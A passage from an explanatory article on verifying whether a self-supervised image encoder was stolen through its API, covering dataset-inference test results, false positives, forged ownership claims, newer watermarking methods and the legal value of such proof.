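4. Compare the average log-likelihoods, $u_P$ for the private pictures and $u_N$ for the test pictures.

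An encoder that wasn't copied was trained on neither group, so the two averages should be about the same. If $u_P$ is significantly higher (p < 0.05), the arbitrator concludes that the encoder is stolen. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

The table gives the p-values for copies made with four kinds of query pictures, and for two honest encoders per target.

| Pictures sent by the thief | CIFAR10 target | SVHN target | ImageNet target |
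|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.040 | $6.4 \times 10^{-41}$ | 0.00033 |
| CIFAR10 | $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.00024 | 0.00015 |
| STL10 | 0.010 | 0.000012 | 0.00011 |
| ImageNet | 0.0063 | 0.0098 | 0.000031 |
| None (honest encoders) | 0.37 and 0.30 | 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.075 and 0.54 |

All 12 copies fall below 0.05, and all six honest encoders are above it. Shuffling the numbers in the vectors, adding zeros or applying a linear transformation didn't hide the copies. This is expected because the arbitrator fits a new model to each suspect's own vectors, which don't have to be arranged like the target's.

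The test is much weaker against copies made with few queries. For the ImageNet encoder, copies made with up to 30,000 ImageNet queries had p-values of 0.11 or more, and the test detected copies only from 40,000 queries upwards. With STL10 images, even a copy made with 50,000 queries went undetected, with a p-value of 0.063. The test might miss a theft that used as few queries as the one from Clarifai, although StolenEncoder's copies might be easier to detect at the same number of queries.

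### Did Cont-Steal defeat dataset inference?

Sha and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite support their claim that Cont-Steal easily bypasses this defence. They report two similarity scores for the copy and the target, but not the p-value from the likelihood test. The copy scored 0.412 for mutual information, which measures how much one encoder's vectors reveal about the other's, and 0.393 for cosine similarity. An independent encoder scored 0.11 and 0.00, so the copy still stood out. The copy's scores fell to 0.17 and 0.00 only after further training on a downstream task.

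Their result does show that a thief can hide the similarity by fine-tuning the copy. Even without fine-tuning, neither the cosine score nor the mutual information score would be reliable proof. In tests by Dziedzic and colleagues, shuffling the vectors lowered one copy's cosine score from 0.504 to 0.002. Shuffling did not change the mutual information score, but two encoders that were not copies scored 0.90 against the SVHN target, close to the copies' 0.94 to 0.96. It is not yet known whether the likelihood test can still detect a fine-tuned copy.

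Sha and colleagues also object that many encoders train on large public datasets. This problem is more basic, because the test actually measures whether an encoder has learned from certain pictures. If a rival trained its own encoder on ImageNet, the test could flag it as a copy of any other ImageNet encoder. The same could happen to two companies that collected many of the same pictures from the web.

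### False positives when an owner checks many encoders

At a threshold of 0.05, the test wrongly flags up to about one honest encoder in 20. Suppose an owner checks 1,001 encoders, one of them stolen, and the test always detects a stolen one. It will flag about 50 honest encoders along with the copy, so a flagged encoder has only about a 2% chance of being stolen. Even with 100 honest encoders, the chance of at least one false accusation is $1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$.

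The owner can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of encoders, which gives 0.00005 for 1,000 encoders. Only four of the 12 copies in the table would still count as stolen at that threshold. The owner would do better to start with a specific suspect, such as a company that bought answers for 100,000 varied pictures shortly before launching a rival service.

The p-value also isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent. Lv and colleagues make a related mistake when they write that an outlier index above 3 means a probability of at least 99.7% that the model has the watermark. The 99.7% reflects how rarely a normal distribution produces such an outlier. The probability that a flagged model is stolen also depends on how common stolen models are among those the owner checks.

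Six honest encoders are too few to confirm the error rate. Even if the test wrongly flagged 39% of honest encoders, there would be a 5% chance that all six passed. They were also easy cases, because they had been trained on different datasets from the target. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that the older test for classifiers wrongly flags honest models trained on different images from the same distribution. *Holmes* (2025) reports that the same test also flagged image classifiers as stolen from one another when their developers had fine-tuned them separately on different datasets.

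The newer test may avoid some of these errors, since it compares the same suspect encoder's outputs on two groups of pictures. But it depends on the two groups coming from the same distribution. Dziedzic and colleagues had to merge and re-split the SVHN dataset because its official training and test pictures differ. An owner whose test pictures differ from the training pictures in this way could accuse an honest company.

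### Dishonest accusers

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows how a dishonest owner can create false evidence against a model that nobody stole. The owner prepares adversarial examples that fool many independent models in the same way, then presents them as a watermark, which an owner adds to a model, or a fingerprint, which is a distinctive property the model already has. The false claims succeeded against every scheme of the general type studied, including in a test on Amazon's Rekognition service.

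*FIT-Print* (2025) finds the same weakness in three newer fingerprinting methods. Registering the evidence with a third party in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the accuser can register examples that will work on models released later. *FIT-Print* proposes a fingerprint with a specific target output, which should be harder to fake.

Lv and colleagues found that an earlier watermark for encoders was easy to forge. That watermark makes classifiers give a wrong answer, but no particular one, when an image contains the trigger. A thief could calculate a patch that had this effect 92.32% of the time and use it to claim ownership of the encoder.

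### Access to the suspect encoder

| Method | What the owner does before release | What the test needs | Evidence on copies made through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard | Fine-tunes the finished encoder | Feature vectors for 100 pictures | Survived attacks similar to the simulated one |
| SSL-WM | Trains or fine-tunes the encoder with a marked pattern | Labels for marked and unmarked pictures | None |
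| Private augmentation | Trains the encoder with an extra task | Feature vectors for rotated pictures | 54% to 64% accuracy, with 50% for an honest encoder |
| Dataset inference | Keeps some pictures out of training | Full access to the encoder and the owner's training data | Detected larger thefts in most tests |

Dziedzic and colleagues assume that the arbitrator, such as a law-enforcement agency, can run the suspect encoder directly. The calculation uses only feature vectors, so an owner could in principle test a suspect encoder through its API. But the ImageNet test used 200,000 private training pictures, and an owner running it through the API would have to send them to the company it suspects of theft.

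The owner also has to avoid detection when testing for a watermark, because a thief who recognises the test pictures could refuse to answer queries that contain them. Lv and colleagues suggest mixing a few marked pictures in with many ordinary ones and spreading the queries over several accounts, a tactic thieves also use.

### Watermarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer work covers a wider range of vision encoders and ways of disguising a copy. *ActiveMark* (2025) protects large vision models that someone later fine-tunes for classification or segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture). In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) use a small pair of networks to hide random watermarks in a model's internal representation of a set of held-out pictures. They report low rates of false detections and missed watermarks. Their work is partly for owners who distribute a model under a licence,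 since a dishonest licensee already has the weights and doesn't need to train an imitation.

Two other methods are closer to the case of a stolen encoder behind an API. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes a fingerprint that should still work after a thief rotates, scales or shifts all the vectors, which could defeat a fixed decoder. *ArmSSL* (2026) watermarks self-supervised encoders and has separate checks for suspects that return vectors and those that return predictions. If the suspect returns vectors, the owner measures the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of probe pictures, which doesn't change if the thief shuffles the numbers in every vector the same way.

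### What proof is worth

Even a reliable test shows only that the suspect encoder probably derives from the owner's encoder or data, not who made the copy or whether they broke the law.

The most direct claim would be for breach of contract, if a customer accepted terms that forbid training a similar model on the returned vectors. The owner would have to link the copy to that customer, and query logs and payment records are better evidence for this than a watermark. A contract also generally binds only its parties, and a company that bought the copy from someone else may never have agreed to the owner's terms.

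A trade-secret claim could reach further, but it raises harder questions. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive also lets people study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to obtain the secret that way. A thief could argue that training on purchased answers is reverse engineering. The provider could reply that its terms prohibited this, so the contract's wording may matter for this claim too.

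The provider would also have to say what the secret is. Cong and colleagues mention that companies may treat architectures and training algorithms as trade secrets, but a thief can copy an encoder without learning either. The provider might instead argue that the secret is the encoder's overall behaviour, although it sells examples of that behaviour to every customer.

Dataset inference can't distinguish a copied encoder from one trained directly on leaked images. The owner would need other evidence to show which of these two wrongs took place.
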